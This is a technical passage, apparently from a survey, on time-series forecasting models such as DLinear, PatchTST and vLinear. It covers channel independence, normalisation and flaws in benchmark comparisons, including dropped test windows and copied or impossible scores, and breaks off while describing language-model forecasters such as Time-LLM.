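Some newer models have "linear" in their names but are not linear in their input. OLinear (Yue and colleagues, 2025) first multiplies each series by a matrix chosen to remove the correlations between time steps. It then mixes the channels with a learned matrix that has one weight for each pair of channels. *vLinear* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaces that matrix with a single learned vector. The model takes one weighted average of all the channels' features and passes it to every channel, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of channels rather than its square.

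These mixing steps are linear because their weights do not depend on the window, but the complete models are nonlinear. A linear forecaster's forecast for the sum of two windows is the sum of its forecasts for each window, apart from the bias. Both models contain layer normalisation, which rescales the features inside the network, and small neural networks with nonlinear activation functions. Either component breaks this rule. The models also combine channels. Their results therefore do not show what a linear map can achieve.

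Yue and colleagues (2026) report an average MSE on Electricity of 0.153 for vLinear, 0.159 for OLinear and 0.212 for DLinear. But Toner and Darlow's closed-form regression, with 720 hours of history and no normalisation, averages 0.160 over the same four horizons. DLinear's higher error is probably due to its short input window, since the OLinear experiments used only 96 steps.

### What a single linear map cannot do

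A linear map applies the same weights to every window, so it cannot adapt its forecasting rule to the kind of series in the window. Suppose half the channels in a dataset follow the rule "0.9 times the previous value, plus noise" and the other half "−0.9 times the previous value, plus noise". The first kind changes slowly and the second keeps switching sign. Both have a variance of 1, so the noise has a variance of 0.19.

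Without noise, one linear map would forecast both kinds of series perfectly by multiplying the value two steps before the target by 0.81, which is both 0.9² and (−0.9)². Slides from the engineering company Bosch (2026) give the general result that a linear model can forecast any noiseless series whose characteristic roots, the numbers that describe its growth and oscillation, are among the model's own. Here the roots are 0.9 and −0.9.

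With noise, this is still the best linear map but no longer a good one. It ignores the latest value, which raises the next one in half the channels and lowers it in the other half. Its mean squared error is 0.34, compared with 0.19 for a forecaster given the rule that applies to each channel, and a longer window does not reduce this error.

If a window ends in 0.5 and 1, the noise in the last step must have been 0.55 under the first rule and 1.45 under the second, which is much less likely. If the noise is normally distributed, these two values alone make the first rule about 114 times as probable as the second. The best forecast is therefore 0.88, close to the first rule's 0.9, while the linear map forecasts 0.41.

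Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, express the best forecast as an average over all the processes that might have produced the window:

forecast = Σₖ P(process k | window) × (forecast under process k).

Both the probabilities and the forecasts they multiply depend on the window. A linear map can only add up multiples of past values, so it cannot multiply one function of the window by another.

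The formula also explains why a model shared by many series may need a long window even when each series has a short memory. Butera's team generated 1,000 series from different processes in which each value depended only on the previous two. Small recurrent networks trained on one series at a time were nearly optimal with two past values, but a single network shared by all the series needed far more past values. The team also gave two time-series foundation models 24 recent values and an older stretch that ended two weeks earlier. On most of the datasets, lengthening the older stretch helped about as much as lengthening the recent window, which suggests that the models use part of their input to identify the kind of series.

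Fitting a separate regression to each channel, as Huang and colleagues sometimes do, solves the problem if each channel follows one process throughout, but does not help if a channel switches between processes. Another remedy is to choose between several linear maps. *Super-Linear* (Nochumsohn, 2026) uses a small gating network to select maps according to the frequencies in the window, and *CATS-Linear* (2025) adds a classification step for a similar purpose. Because the choice depends on the window, neither model is linear as a whole.

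The standard datasets offer some evidence of this limit, mainly Traffic. With 720 steps of history, Toner and Darlow's closed-form regression has an average MSE of 0.410 on that dataset, while a comparison cited by Ait Yahia and colleagues reports 0.394 for PatchTST with the same window. Ait Yahia's team attributes the gap between linear models and PatchTST on Traffic to linearity. Correlations between roads cannot explain the gap, because PatchTST also forecasts each channel only from its own past.

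## PatchTST: a transformer that reads segments of one series

Nie and colleagues presented PatchTST as a direct reply to DLinear. They accepted that a linear model had beaten the existing transformers, but blamed what the tokens contained rather than attention. In Informer and most of its successors, a token holds the readings of every channel at one time step. One reading means little by itself, as Zeng and colleagues had also argued, and a token that combines hundreds of channels gives all of them the same attention weights. In PatchTST, each token is a patch, a short run of consecutive values from a single channel. The rest of the model is an ordinary transformer encoder.

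### One window through the model

Suppose the model has to forecast the next 96 hours for one customer in the Electricity dataset from the last 336. It first applies instance normalisation. It then cuts the window into patches of 16 hours, each starting 8 hours after the one before. The first patch covers hours 1 to 16, the second hours 9 to 24, and the 41st hours 321 to 336. Before cutting, the model adds eight copies of the last value to the end of the window, which makes room for a 42nd patch. With patch length P and stride S, the number of patches is

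N = ⌊(L − P)/S⌋ + 2,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A window of 336 steps gives 320/8 + 2 = 42 patches, and a window of 512 gives 496/8 + 2 = 64. Nie and colleagues call these versions PatchTST/42 and PatchTST/64.

A linear layer converts the 16 values of each patch into a vector of 128 numbers, and the model adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The 42 vectors pass through three transformer layers. The model joins the resulting vectors into one list of 5,376 numbers (42 × 128), and a final linear layer turns this list into the 96 forecasts. Lastly, the model reverses the normalisation. As in DLinear, all 321 customers share the same weights, but no customer's data affects another's forecast.

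Like DLinear, PatchTST therefore forecasts directly and ends in a linear layer. It is small compared with language models, but its output layer alone has 5,376 × 96 = 516,096 weights, eight times as many as DLinear's two layers combined with the same window and horizon. For ETTh1, ETTh2 and ILI, the team shortened the vectors to 16 numbers to limit overfitting.

PatchTST's attention weights depend on the input window, unlike the weights of a linear map. In the paper's plots for several electricity customers, similar series had similar attention patterns and unrelated series had different ones.

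Instance normalisation also has more effect in PatchTST than in a linear model, where the division by the standard deviation cancels out almost completely. PatchTST's network receives only the shape of the window, so if every input value doubles and then rises by 100, the forecast does the same. This protects against drift, but it also removes information about whether the current level is unusually high, even when that would help predict a fall.

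Attention compares every token with every other, so it takes much less computation with patches. There are 112,896 pairs with 336 single-step tokens and 1,764 with 42 patches, a reduction by a factor of 64, the square of the stride. Training time fell by less, presumably because the other computations do not shrink as fast. It fell by a factor of 22 on Traffic (from 10,040 to 464 seconds), 19 on Electricity, and 4 on Weather.

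### Longer history, patches and pretraining

Nie and colleagues used the Traffic dataset at T = 96 to separate the effects of a longer window, patches and pretraining. All the PatchTST versions in this table treat each channel separately.

| Model | Window | Tokens | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST, single steps | 96 | 96 | 0.518 |
| PatchTST, every fourth step | 380 | 96 | 0.447 |
| PatchTST, single steps | 336 | 336 | 0.397 |
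| PatchTST, patches | 336 | 42 | 0.367 |
| PatchTST, patches and pretraining | 336 | 42 | 0.349 |
| DLinear | 336 | n/a | 0.410 |

The longer window lowered the error the most, by 0.121, and patches then lowered it by another 0.030. The second row has the same number of tokens as the first but spreads them over four times as much history, and its error is also much lower. With 336 steps, the transformer beat DLinear even without patches.

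Patches also reduced the error with the short window, from 0.518 to 0.477. The team tried patch lengths of up to 40 steps and found similar errors throughout. Lengths of 8 to 16 were generally a good choice.

The pretraining uses no text and, in this case, no outside data. The researchers hid 40 per cent of the patches in each training window, trained the network to fill them in, and then trained it to forecast. With a window of 512 steps, the paper's full results give 0.352 for the pretrained model, rather than 0.349, and 0.360 for PatchTST without pretraining. Pretraining therefore improved accuracy by about 2 per cent.

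Pretraining on a different dataset was less reliable. Pretraining on Electricity raised the model's error on Traffic from 0.360 to 0.388, but lowered its error on Weather slightly, from 0.149 to 0.145. Electricity and Traffic are both hourly and have strong daily cycles, so even closely related pretraining data can fail to help.

### What channel independence contributes

Nie and colleagues also removed patches and channel independence in turn. The next table gives the MSE at T = 96.

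| Dataset | Patches and channel independence | Channel independence only | Patches only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.367 | 0.397 | 0.595 | out of memory |
| Electricity | 0.130 | 0.136 | 0.196 | 0.205 |
| Weather | 0.152 | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.177 |
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.365 | 0.416 | 0.455 |

Removing channel independence hurt accuracy more than removing patches on all four datasets. On Traffic, the version with patches but no channel independence had an error of 0.595, which is worse than DLinear and slightly worse than FEDformer's 0.576. On ETTh1, the model did better without patches.

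The size of the Traffic effect depends on how the team mixed the channels. Their mixing version puts the patches of all channels from the same hours into one token, so on Traffic a linear layer has to compress 862 × 16 = 13,792 values into a short vector for each token. Differences in training length may also have contributed. The team cut the maximum number of passes through the data from 100 to 20 for the ablation on Traffic and Electricity, but the full model has the same scores as in the main comparison, so it may have trained for longer than the reduced versions.

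Mixing channels raises the error much less when each patch stays a separate token and attention runs across the patches of all channels. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025) tested this version. On Electricity at T = 96, its error was 0.141, compared with 0.196 for the mixing version in the original ablation and about 0.13 for standard PatchTST. Averaged over the four horizons, its error was higher than standard PatchTST's on five of the six datasets where it fitted in memory, by at most 7 per cent, and lower on Weather. Mixing still didn't help on most of the standard datasets, but the figure of 0.595 greatly overstates the harm.

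Channel independence also helped Informer, one of the transformers that DLinear had beaten. When Nie and colleagues gave Informer one channel at a time, its MSE at T = 96 fell from 3.755 to 0.390 on ETTh2 and from 0.300 to 0.174 on Weather, where DLinear scored 0.176. Its MSE on Traffic barely changed. Autoformer and FEDformer improved in some settings and got worse in others. Part of DLinear's original advantage may therefore have come from treating channels separately, which Zeng and colleagues did not test on its own.

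### Why ignoring related channels can help

A model that sees every channel can do worse than one that sees a single channel, because it has to learn which of the extra information is useful. A regression that predicts one electricity customer's next hour from that customer's last 336 hours has 336 weights. Including the same hours for the other 320 customers adds 107,520 weights, but the training period has only about 18,400 hours, so many of those weights would fit coincidences.

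Channel independence instead uses the other customers' series as extra training examples. At each position of the window, the shared network gets 321 examples of the same task. These examples are not independent, since many customers follow similar routines, but they cover a much wider range of patterns than one customer's series could.

Nie and colleagues tested this explanation on the Weather dataset. The channel-independent model needed less training data to reach a low error than the channel-mixing version, which began to overfit after a few passes through the data. They also suggested that when a model mixes channels, noise in one spreads to the others.

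Another reason is that a related channel may add nothing new. If two customers both use more power in the evening, their series are strongly correlated, but each customer's own past already shows the evening peak. *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) distinguishes between a channel that is related to the target, one that improves a forecast and one that a trained model uses. In its experiments, neural forecasters did use other channels, but the channels they relied on most matched poorly with those that helped in controlled tests, and also differed from model to model.

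A Granger test measures whether one channel helps to predict another beyond the target's own past. It fits one regression with the target's past values and a second that also includes k past values of the other channel, and then computes

F = [(S₁ − S₂)/k] / [S₂/(n − p)],

where S₁ and S₂ are the two regressions' sums of squared errors, n is the number of observations and p is the number of coefficients in the second regression. If the other channel is useless, F is about 1 on average. With 30 past values, Abdelmalak and colleagues found an average F of 2.46 on the standard datasets and 335 on simulated systems of coupled differential equations. With 192, the averages were 1.23 and 35.

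The researchers take the decline as a sign that other channels matter less when a model sees more of the target's own history. That is plausible, but some of the fall comes from the formula, which divides the improvement by k. If only the most recent values of the other channel are useful, adding older ones lowers F. The contrast between the two groups of datasets is more convincing than the trend within each.

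### When it should hurt

Channel independence should reduce accuracy when another channel contains early information that the target's own past lacks. For example, rain in the hills raises a river's flow some hours later. The flow record shows no sign of the rise until the water arrives, so a model that reads only that record will fail to predict it.

*Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) points out a separate limitation, which is that channel-independent models with shared weights apply one forecasting rule to every channel, though it may not suit them all. PatchTST can adapt its rule to the shape of the window, but if two channels' recent histories differ only in level and scale, their forecasts will also differ only in level and scale, even if one channel records temperature and the other rainfall. The paper's remedy is to train a shared model, then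 adjust it for each channel.

Abdelmalak and colleagues tested models on six simulated systems with coupled channels, including a double pendulum, in which the motion of each arm affects the other. They built each of four architectures with and without channel mixing. The versions with mixing did better in 18 of the 24 comparisons, but PatchTST did better without it on four of the six systems. The best model overall was Crossformer, a transformer that applies attention first across time and then across channels. On the double pendulum at T = 96, its MSE was 0.083, compared with 0.322 for PatchTST.

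Most of that gap has little to do with other channels, however. Crossformer still scored 0.090 after the researchers removed its attention across channels. In a noiseless system like this one, a long enough record of one variable usually determines the others, so a model that handles time well can recover much of the missing information from a single channel. PatchTST apparently didn't handle time well enough to do this. When a channel-mixing model beats PatchTST, the result is therefore weak evidence that mixing helps unless the researchers also test that model without mixing.

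### DLinear, NLinear and the effect of normalisation

Nie and colleagues compared PatchTST/42 with DLinear using the same input window, 336 steps for most datasets and 104 weeks for ILI. PatchTST had the lower MSE in 30 of 32 comparisons. At T = 96, its MSE was 0.367 on Traffic, 0.152 on Weather and 0.130 on Electricity, compared with 0.410, 0.176 and 0.140 for DLinear. By T = 720, the gap had shrunk to 1 per cent or less on Weather and Electricity but was still 7 per cent on Traffic.

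On ETTm1 and ETTm2, the two models' scores mostly differed by 1 to 3 per cent. At T = 720 on ETTm1, PatchTST led by 0.005, slightly less than the standard deviation of its score across five training runs. On ETTh1, the models tied at T = 96, and DLinear won at T = 192 with an error of 0.405, against 0.414 for PatchTST. PatchTST averaged 0.413 over the five runs there, so an unlucky initialization does not explain the result.

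PatchTST's largest leads were on ETTh2 and ILI. At T = 720 on ETTh2, it scored 0.379 and DLinear scored 0.605. But PatchTST normalises each window and DLinear does not. NLinear, which normalises by the window's last value, had already scored 0.394 in the DLinear paper. This step closes 93 per cent of the gap without attention or patches. Nie and colleagues took DLinear's scores from that paper but left NLinear out of their comparison.

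The table below shows the MSE averaged over the four horizons. The NLinear scores come from Zeng and colleagues. The other scores come from Nie and colleagues, who also trained PatchTST without instance normalisation.

| Dataset | PatchTST/42 | PatchTST/42 without normalisation | DLinear | NLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.396 | 0.452 | 0.434 | 0.433 |
| Electricity | 0.162 | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.169 |
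| Weather | 0.230 | 0.229 | 0.246 | 0.254 |
| ETTh1 | 0.417 | 0.442 | 0.423 | 0.413 |
| ETTh2 | 0.331 | 0.463 | 0.431 | 0.343 |
| ETTm1 | 0.352 | 0.371 | 0.357 | 0.366 |
| ETTm2 | 0.258 | 0.272 | 0.267 | 0.258 |
| ILI | 1.539 | 4.260 | 2.169 | 1.731 |

NLinear closes about 70 per cent of the gap on ILI, matches PatchTST on ETTm2 and beats it on ETTh1 at all four horizons. PatchTST still beats NLinear in 27 of the 32 individual comparisons, though often by small margins on the ETT sets.

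Without normalisation, PatchTST is less accurate than DLinear in 21 of 32 comparisons, equal in two and more accurate in nine, eight of them on Weather and Electricity. Nie and colleagues describe the benefit of normalisation as slight and credit their model's accuracy mainly to patches and channel independence. That is reasonable for their intended comparison with the older transformers, most of which PatchTST beats even without normalisation, but normalisation decides most of the results against DLinear.

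Normalisation explains only part of PatchTST's advantage. On Traffic, NLinear is no better than DLinear, and PatchTST beats both only when it normalises its input, so the advantage there seems to require both normalisation and a nonlinear model. On Weather, PatchTST is ahead with or without normalisation, so its lead must come from something else.

PatchTST may have beaten DLinear because DLinear's window was too short or its training poor. Toner and Darlow's closed-form regression, with instance normalisation and 720 steps of history, scored 0.141 on Weather at T = 96, against 0.147 for PatchTST with a window of the same length. The regression also did better on ETTh2, with 0.270 against 0.279, and the two were nearly equal on ETTh1 and ETTm2. PatchTST did better by 5 per cent on Traffic, 4 per cent on ETTm1 and 2 per cent on Electricity. These scores come from separate experiments, so small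 differences mean little, but they suggest that Traffic is the best evidence for PatchTST over a well-fitted linear model.

Even a clear win on Traffic does not show that attention is responsible, because every version in the original ablation contains attention. In the vLinear paper, Yue and colleagues replaced the attention in PatchTST with a weighted average of the tokens, with learned weights that are the same for every window. With 96 steps of history, the error fell on all seven datasets they tried, for example from 0.208 to 0.180 on Electricity. The modified model still contains the small nonlinear networks that process each token, and these may be enough to adapt the forecast to the window. Each window had only 12 patches, so attention had few tokens to combine, and the result might differ with a longer window.

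### What later models kept

PatchTST has three main components that soon became common in other forecasters: patches, channel independence and instance normalisation. Most systems built around a text-pretrained language model use some or all of them, because patches give the language model a short sequence of vectors and separate channels let one model handle datasets with any number of channels. *STELLA* (2025), for example, encodes each channel separately before its language model combines them.

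A language-model forecaster with these components may therefore beat DLinear for the same reasons PatchTST does, regardless of what its backbone learned from text. PatchTST, or a simplified relative such as PAttn, is a more informative baseline than DLinear because it shares more of the forecaster's components outside the backbone.

The first time-series foundation models also mostly handled one channel at a time. Newer ones accept several, but *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that they often make poor use of the extra channels. In one test, the target was an exact copy of another channel, delayed by 8 or 16 steps, and the models were given that channel's history. Chronos-2 benefited strongly, but TimesFM-3 and three other models did hardly better than with the target's history alone. A sparse linear regression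 fitted to the same window predicted the target almost perfectly.

Models trained on a single dataset have made more progress with mixing. On PEMS03, a dataset of California highway traffic flow, vLinear had an average MSE of 0.093 and PatchTST 0.180, both with 96 steps of history. Without its mixing step, vLinear scored 0.146, so mixing accounts for about 60 per cent of its lead. vLinear also beat PatchTST on the standard Traffic dataset, by 0.440 to 0.531, but only because of the short window; with 336 steps, PatchTST averages 0.396.

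Chameleon, a more recent model, makes it clearer where mixing channels matters. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Dependent State Space Model for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, kept PatchTST's single-channel patches but replaced attention with a recurrent network, which updates a memory from one patch to the next. The model then corrects each channel's memory using the other channels, and a learned gate can reduce this correction where it does not help. The team used the validation data to choose the window length for each model.

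Removing the correction raised the MSE by an average of 61 per cent on two simulated systems and two PEMS datasets. On PEMS08, where congestion can travel from one sensor to the next, the increase was 27 per cent. The increase was only 2.3 per cent on Traffic, 0.6 per cent on ETTh2 and 0.04 per cent on ETTm2.

Wu and colleagues did not include PatchTST in their comparison, but the published Traffic scores can be compared roughly. Averaged over the four horizons, Chameleon scored 0.364 with the correction and about 0.372 without it, while PatchTST/64 scored 0.391. Mixing channels therefore accounts for less than a third of Chameleon's lead over PatchTST/64 on that dataset.

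## How far the rankings depend on the test setup

Many of the leads in the previous sections are only a few per cent, and differences that small may come from the way researchers ran the test. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 14 datasets in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, training about 5,000 networks to find good hyperparameters. They found that slight changes to the setup or the error measure undermined the common belief that each new model improves on the last.

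The first version of their paper, *Position* (2025), covers five models and more than 3,500 networks, also on 14 datasets. The five models are DLinear; PatchTST; iTransformer, which turns each channel's whole window into one token; TimeMixer, a feed-forward network that works on several time scales; and TimeXer, a transformer designed to use outside variables. The team then added its own model, iPatch, which combines ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST.

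The next table gives each model's averages over the 14 datasets. The last column is calculated from the team's counts of how often each model beat each of the others.

| Model | Average MSE | Average MAE | Average rank of six | Average rank without iPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.570 | 0.426 | 3.71 | 2.93 |
| iPatch | 0.604 | 0.431 | 3.07 | n/a |
| TimeXer | 0.712 | 0.470 | 3.43 | 2.93 |
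| PatchTST | 0.738 | 0.476 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| DLinear | 0.797 | 0.494 | 3.71 | 3.21 |
| TimeMixer | 2,408 | 2.675 | 3.57 | 3.00 |

iTransformer has the lowest average MSE, 28 per cent below DLinear's, but the two tie for last place among the six models by average rank. A few datasets with large errors dominate an average, and the team saw substantial differences between models on only two of the 14 datasets, BenzeneConcentration and MotorImagery. TimeMixer's average MSE of 2,408 must come from a complete failure on at least one dataset, yet its average rank is better than DLinear's because ranks don't reflect the size of the differences in error.

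Ranks also depend on which models are compared. Three models tie for first place when iPatch is left out. Adding iPatch moves iTransformer from joint first to joint last. iTransformer's forecasts are the same, but iPatch beats it on 11 of the 14 datasets.

PatchTST beat DLinear on eight of 14 datasets and lost on the other six. In the original PatchTST paper, it had the lower average error on all eight datasets tested. The two results don't contradict each other, because several of the 14 datasets are new and the team that ran the 14-dataset comparison tuned both models. But the original result is little help in predicting how the models will compare on other data.

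### What the statistical tests can detect

The Friedman test checks whether a set of average ranks differs more than chance would explain. With N datasets and k models whose average ranks are R₁ to R_k, the statistic is

χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × Σⱼ (Rⱼ − (k + 1)/2)².

If all six models were equally good, every average rank would be close to 3.5. The squared differences from 3.5 in the table add up to 0.286, and multiplying this by 12 × 14/42 = 4 gives a statistic of 1.14. It would need to exceed about 11 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. *Position* gives a p-value of 0.95, so six equally good models would produce differences at least this large 95 per cent of the time. In the Nemenyi test, a common follow-up, two average ranks would need to differ by about 2.0 for the difference to be significant, and the largest difference here is 0.64.

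The team also compared the models in pairs with a sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a split of wins at least as uneven as the one observed. Only iPatch's 11 wins over iTransformer were significant, with a reported p-value of 0.05. That result is weaker than it looks. The exact two-sided probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 is 0.057, and six models form 15 pairs, so one would expect about 0.9 such splits by chance even if all the models were equally good. However, the team had designed iPatch as an upgrade of iTransformer, so this was the natural pair to examine.

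However, a test on 14 datasets can easily miss a real difference. A model needs 12 wins to get a p-value below 0.05, and one that was truly better on 70 per cent of all such datasets would reach 12 only about one time in six. The results therefore do not show that the models are equally good, even though they do not establish any model as the best.

### Which data suit linear models and which suit transformers

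Two earlier benchmarks, *TFB* and BasicTS+, address when linear models or transformers work better. *TFB* covers 21 methods on 8,068 single series and 14 methods on 25 multivariate datasets. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented BasicTS+ in *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*. According to *Position*'s summary, both papers recommend linear models for data with a rising trend, a marked shift between the training and test periods, or no clear pattern. They recommend transformers for data with clear patterns, strong internal similarities or nonlinear structure. Both also advise mixing channels only when they closely resemble one another.

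Brigato's team doubts these guidelines. Shao and colleagues based them on a comparison that left out PatchTST, which had done about as well as the linear models in their full results. When Brigato's team repeated the comparison with PatchTST and DLinear, PatchTST won on both Exchange-Rate, which has no clear pattern, and PedestrianCounts, which has one. The team also did not find that iTransformer, which mixes channels, gained on PatchTST as the channels became more alike. Two datasets are too few to establish a guideline or, as the team admits, to refute one.

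DLinear and PatchTST are hard to compare fairly because only PatchTST normalises each window. Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026) measured how much such preprocessing matters in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*. They tested 11 models on about 29,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition, running each model with 16 combinations of preprocessing methods, such as scaling the values or forecasting the change from one step to the next.

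When the data wasn't preprocessed, every model that does some preprocessing itself, including PatchTST, had a lower error than every model that doesn't. The same was true with standard scaling, the only preprocessing most benchmarks apply. Forecasting changes instead of levels greatly improved linear regression and Informer. Choosing the best combination of preprocessing steps for each series cut the models' errors by about 27 to 87 per cent, and models without built-in preprocessing improved the most. Most of these series are short quarterly records with a horizon of eight steps, so the percentages don't carry over to Electricity or Traffic. But they do suggest that missing preprocessing explains some of the poor results reported for linear models.

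### Unequal tuning

A baseline can score badly because nobody tuned it. On Weather at T = 96, DLinear had an MSE of 0.198 with the settings that *Position* applied to all models and 0.168 after tuning, a reduction of 15 per cent. PatchTST's published MSE of 0.152 is 23 per cent lower than DLinear's score before tuning, but only 10 per cent lower than its score after tuning.

A comparison can be unfair even when every model has the same settings. TSLib, a widely used collection of forecasting code, gives every model a window of 96 steps by default, and Abdelmalak notes that most comparisons use this length. It favours models that work well with little history. Later papers with uniform settings list DLinear's error on Weather as 0.195 or 0.196, compared with the original 0.176, because DLinear needs a long window. It had benefited from unequal windows in 2022.

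A new model's advantage may also disappear when its rivals are tuned. TimeMixer ranked first throughout its original paper, but when Brigato's team ran the hyperparameter search that paper describes, TimeMixer, iTransformer and PatchTST performed about equally.

Nie and colleagues tuned their baselines by running FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer with six window lengths each and keeping the best results. On ETTh2 at T = 96, this cut Informer's MSE from the previously published 3.755 to 1.549. But even a careful rerun can miss a published score. On Weather at T = 96, FEDformer's best MSE was 0.238, about 10 per cent higher than the published 0.217, even though the published score used a window of 96 steps, one of the six lengths they tried.

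### Test windows that were never scored

Forecasting code processes test windows in batches. If the number of windows is not a multiple of the batch size, the last batch is incomplete, and much of the public code discarded it. The discarded windows were always the latest, because the code kept them in chronological order. Two models with different batch sizes were therefore scored on different data.

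Luke Darlow, who co-wrote the analysis of linear models described earlier, found the error, and the developers of FITS traced it to the code for Informer. The code for Autoformer, FEDformer, DLinear and PatchTST also contained it. It went unnoticed partly because keeping the incomplete batch would have crashed a later step that required batches of equal size. TimesNet and iTransformer were unaffected because their code tested one window at a time.

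The number of lost windows follows from the size of the test period.

| Dataset and horizon | Test windows | Lost, batch size 32 | Lost, batch size 128 | Lost, batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, T = 96 | 2,785 | 1 | 97 | 225 |
| ETTh1, T = 192 | 2,689 | 1 | 1 | 129 |
| ETTh1, T = 720 | 2,161 | 17 | 113 | 113 |
| Exchange-Rate, T = 720 | 798 | 30 | 30 | 286 |
| ILI, T = 24 | 170 | 10 | 42 | 170 |

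On ILI, a batch size of 128 excludes a quarter of the test samples from scoring, and a batch size of 512 excludes all of them. Datasets with tens of thousands of time steps lose only a small share.

The FITS team corrected the code and reran the older models. On ETTh2 at T = 336, PatchTST's MSE was 0.367, compared with 0.331 in its original paper. The windows dropped by the old code could explain the difference. With a batch size of 128, it would have dropped 113 of 2,545 windows. To account for the whole difference, those windows would need an average error of about 1.14, three and a half times that of the rest, which is plausible for the end of a drifting series.

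Dropped test windows cannot explain every change. On ETTh1 at T = 192, one of the few settings in which DLinear had beaten PatchTST, DLinear's error rose from 0.405 to 0.443 and PatchTST's was 0.413, so the order reversed. But at this horizon, a batch size of 32, 64 or 128 drops only one window, and that window would need an error of about 100 to raise the average that much. Unless DLinear's batches were larger, most of the increase must come from something else, such as different training settings or a different random start. On Traffic and Electricity at T = 96, both models' scores stayed within 1 per cent of the originals.

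### Copied scores

Running every baseline takes a lot of compute, so researchers often copy scores from earlier papers. Zeng and colleagues took their results for FEDformer, Autoformer, Informer and LogTrans from the FEDformer paper and ran Pyraformer themselves. Nie and colleagues then copied the DLinear, Pyraformer and LogTrans results from Zeng's table. Copying carries over the old window lengths, the dropped batches and misprints.

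Readers can detect some misprints without rerunning any experiments, because the MSE can never be smaller than the square of the MAE. The difference between the MSE and the squared MAE is the variance of the absolute errors, which cannot be negative. For Pyraformer on ILI at T = 24, Zeng's table lists an MSE of 1.420 and an MAE of 2.012. The square of 2.012 is 4.05, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. At the other three horizons, the MAE is similar and the MSE is between 7.39 and 7.66, so the true MSE at T = 24 was probably above 7.

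If Pyraformer's score of 1.420 were correct, it would be the best in that row of Zeng's table, ahead of NLinear's 1.683, and would contradict the claim that the linear models win in all cases. The table gives the improvement as 47.86 per cent, which is NLinear's lead over FEDformer's 3.228, so whoever calculated it did not use Pyraformer's score. The impossible pair reappears in Nie's table, where Pyraformer seems to beat the 42-patch version of PatchTST, which scored 1.522.

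Zeng's table contains at least two more impossible pairs of MSE and MAE. Pyraformer has an MSE of 0.376 and an MAE of 1.105 on Exchange-Rate at T = 96. LogTrans has an MSE of 1.124 and an MAE of 1.604 on ETTh2 at T = 336, and Nie's table repeats this pair as well. LogTrans's MSE on ETTm1 at the same horizon is also 1.124, so someone may have copied the number into the wrong row.

The check misses errors in the other direction, such as an MSE that is too high. Pyraformer's MSE on Traffic is 2.085 at T = 96 and about 0.87 at the three longer horizons, while its MAE hardly changes. The 2.085 is possible but suspicious. None of these entries affects the comparison between DLinear and PatchTST, but they show that papers can copy numbers from earlier papers without anyone checking them against each other.

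### How large a gap has to be

Despite these problems, the standard datasets are useful. They expose large failures, such as Informer's error of 3.755 on ETTh2 at T = 96, where repeating the last value gives an error of 0.432. They also let outsiders find mistakes by comparing results. The 10 per cent change in FEDformer's score was noticeable only because the two teams had used the same data. Brigato's team also wants to keep shared tests, but to standardise them and add more datasets on which models' results differ.

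These datasets cannot rank models that are nearly equally good. When the scores come from different papers, a gap of less than about 10 per cent is weak evidence, because reruns of the same model have differed by that much. A gap of 10 to 20 per cent is meaningful only if the researchers tuned the baseline as thoroughly as the new model, since tuning alone improved DLinear by 15 per cent on Weather. Larger gaps are harder to dismiss, but a badly chosen window more than doubled Informer's error on ETTh2.

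Smaller gaps can be meaningful within a single experiment if every model has the same test windows and a comparable search for settings, and if the gap is several times the variation between training runs. A lead of 2 per cent on all 14 datasets is better evidence of a general advantage than a lead of 20 per cent on one. On the nine standard datasets, a model needs eight wins to pass a sign test. Even that is too lenient, because the four ETT datasets come from two electrical transformers. Counting each transformer once leaves seven datasets, and a model would have to win on all of them. Counting the four horizons separately, as in PatchTST's 30 wins out of 32 against DLinear, adds little evidence because they share the same test period.

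By these standards, a language-model forecaster that beats a copied PatchTST score by 3 per cent has not shown that it is more accurate.

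## Removing the language model from three forecasters

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, removed the language model from three well-known forecasters, OneFitsAll, Time-LLM and CALF, and retrained what was left. They tested these simpler versions on the nine standard datasets plus four others, which record Covid deaths, New York taxi rides, cash withdrawals and economic indicators. The simpler versions were usually about as accurate as the originals, or more accurate.

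### How the three systems work

All three systems use the language model as a backbone and forecast directly, through a linear output layer.

OneFitsAll, also known as GPT4TS, has the simplest design of the three. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2023) argued in *One Fits All* that there was too little time-series data to pretrain a large model, so they used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model pretrained on text. Their system normalises each window, cuts it into patches and uses a linear layer to turn each patch into a vector of the size GPT-2 accepts. The patches then pass through GPT-2's first six layers. The attention layers and the small networks that process each token are frozen, so they keep their pretrained weights. Training adjusts only GPT-2's position embeddings and layer normalisation, along with the new input and output layers.

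In *TIME-LLM*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023) completely froze the language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. A language model stores a vector, called a word embedding, for every word piece in its vocabulary. Time-LLM combines these embeddings into a much smaller set of "text prototypes". An attention layer then compares each patch with the prototypes and replaces it with a weighted average of vectors computed from them. The idea is that some prototypes will come to represent phrases such as "short up" or "steady down".

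Time-LLM also puts a text prompt before the patches. The prompt describes the dataset, states the task and lists statistics about the window, such as its minimum, maximum, median and trend. LLaMA processes the prompt and the patches together. The system then discards the outputs for the prompt and passes those for the patches to a linear output layer.

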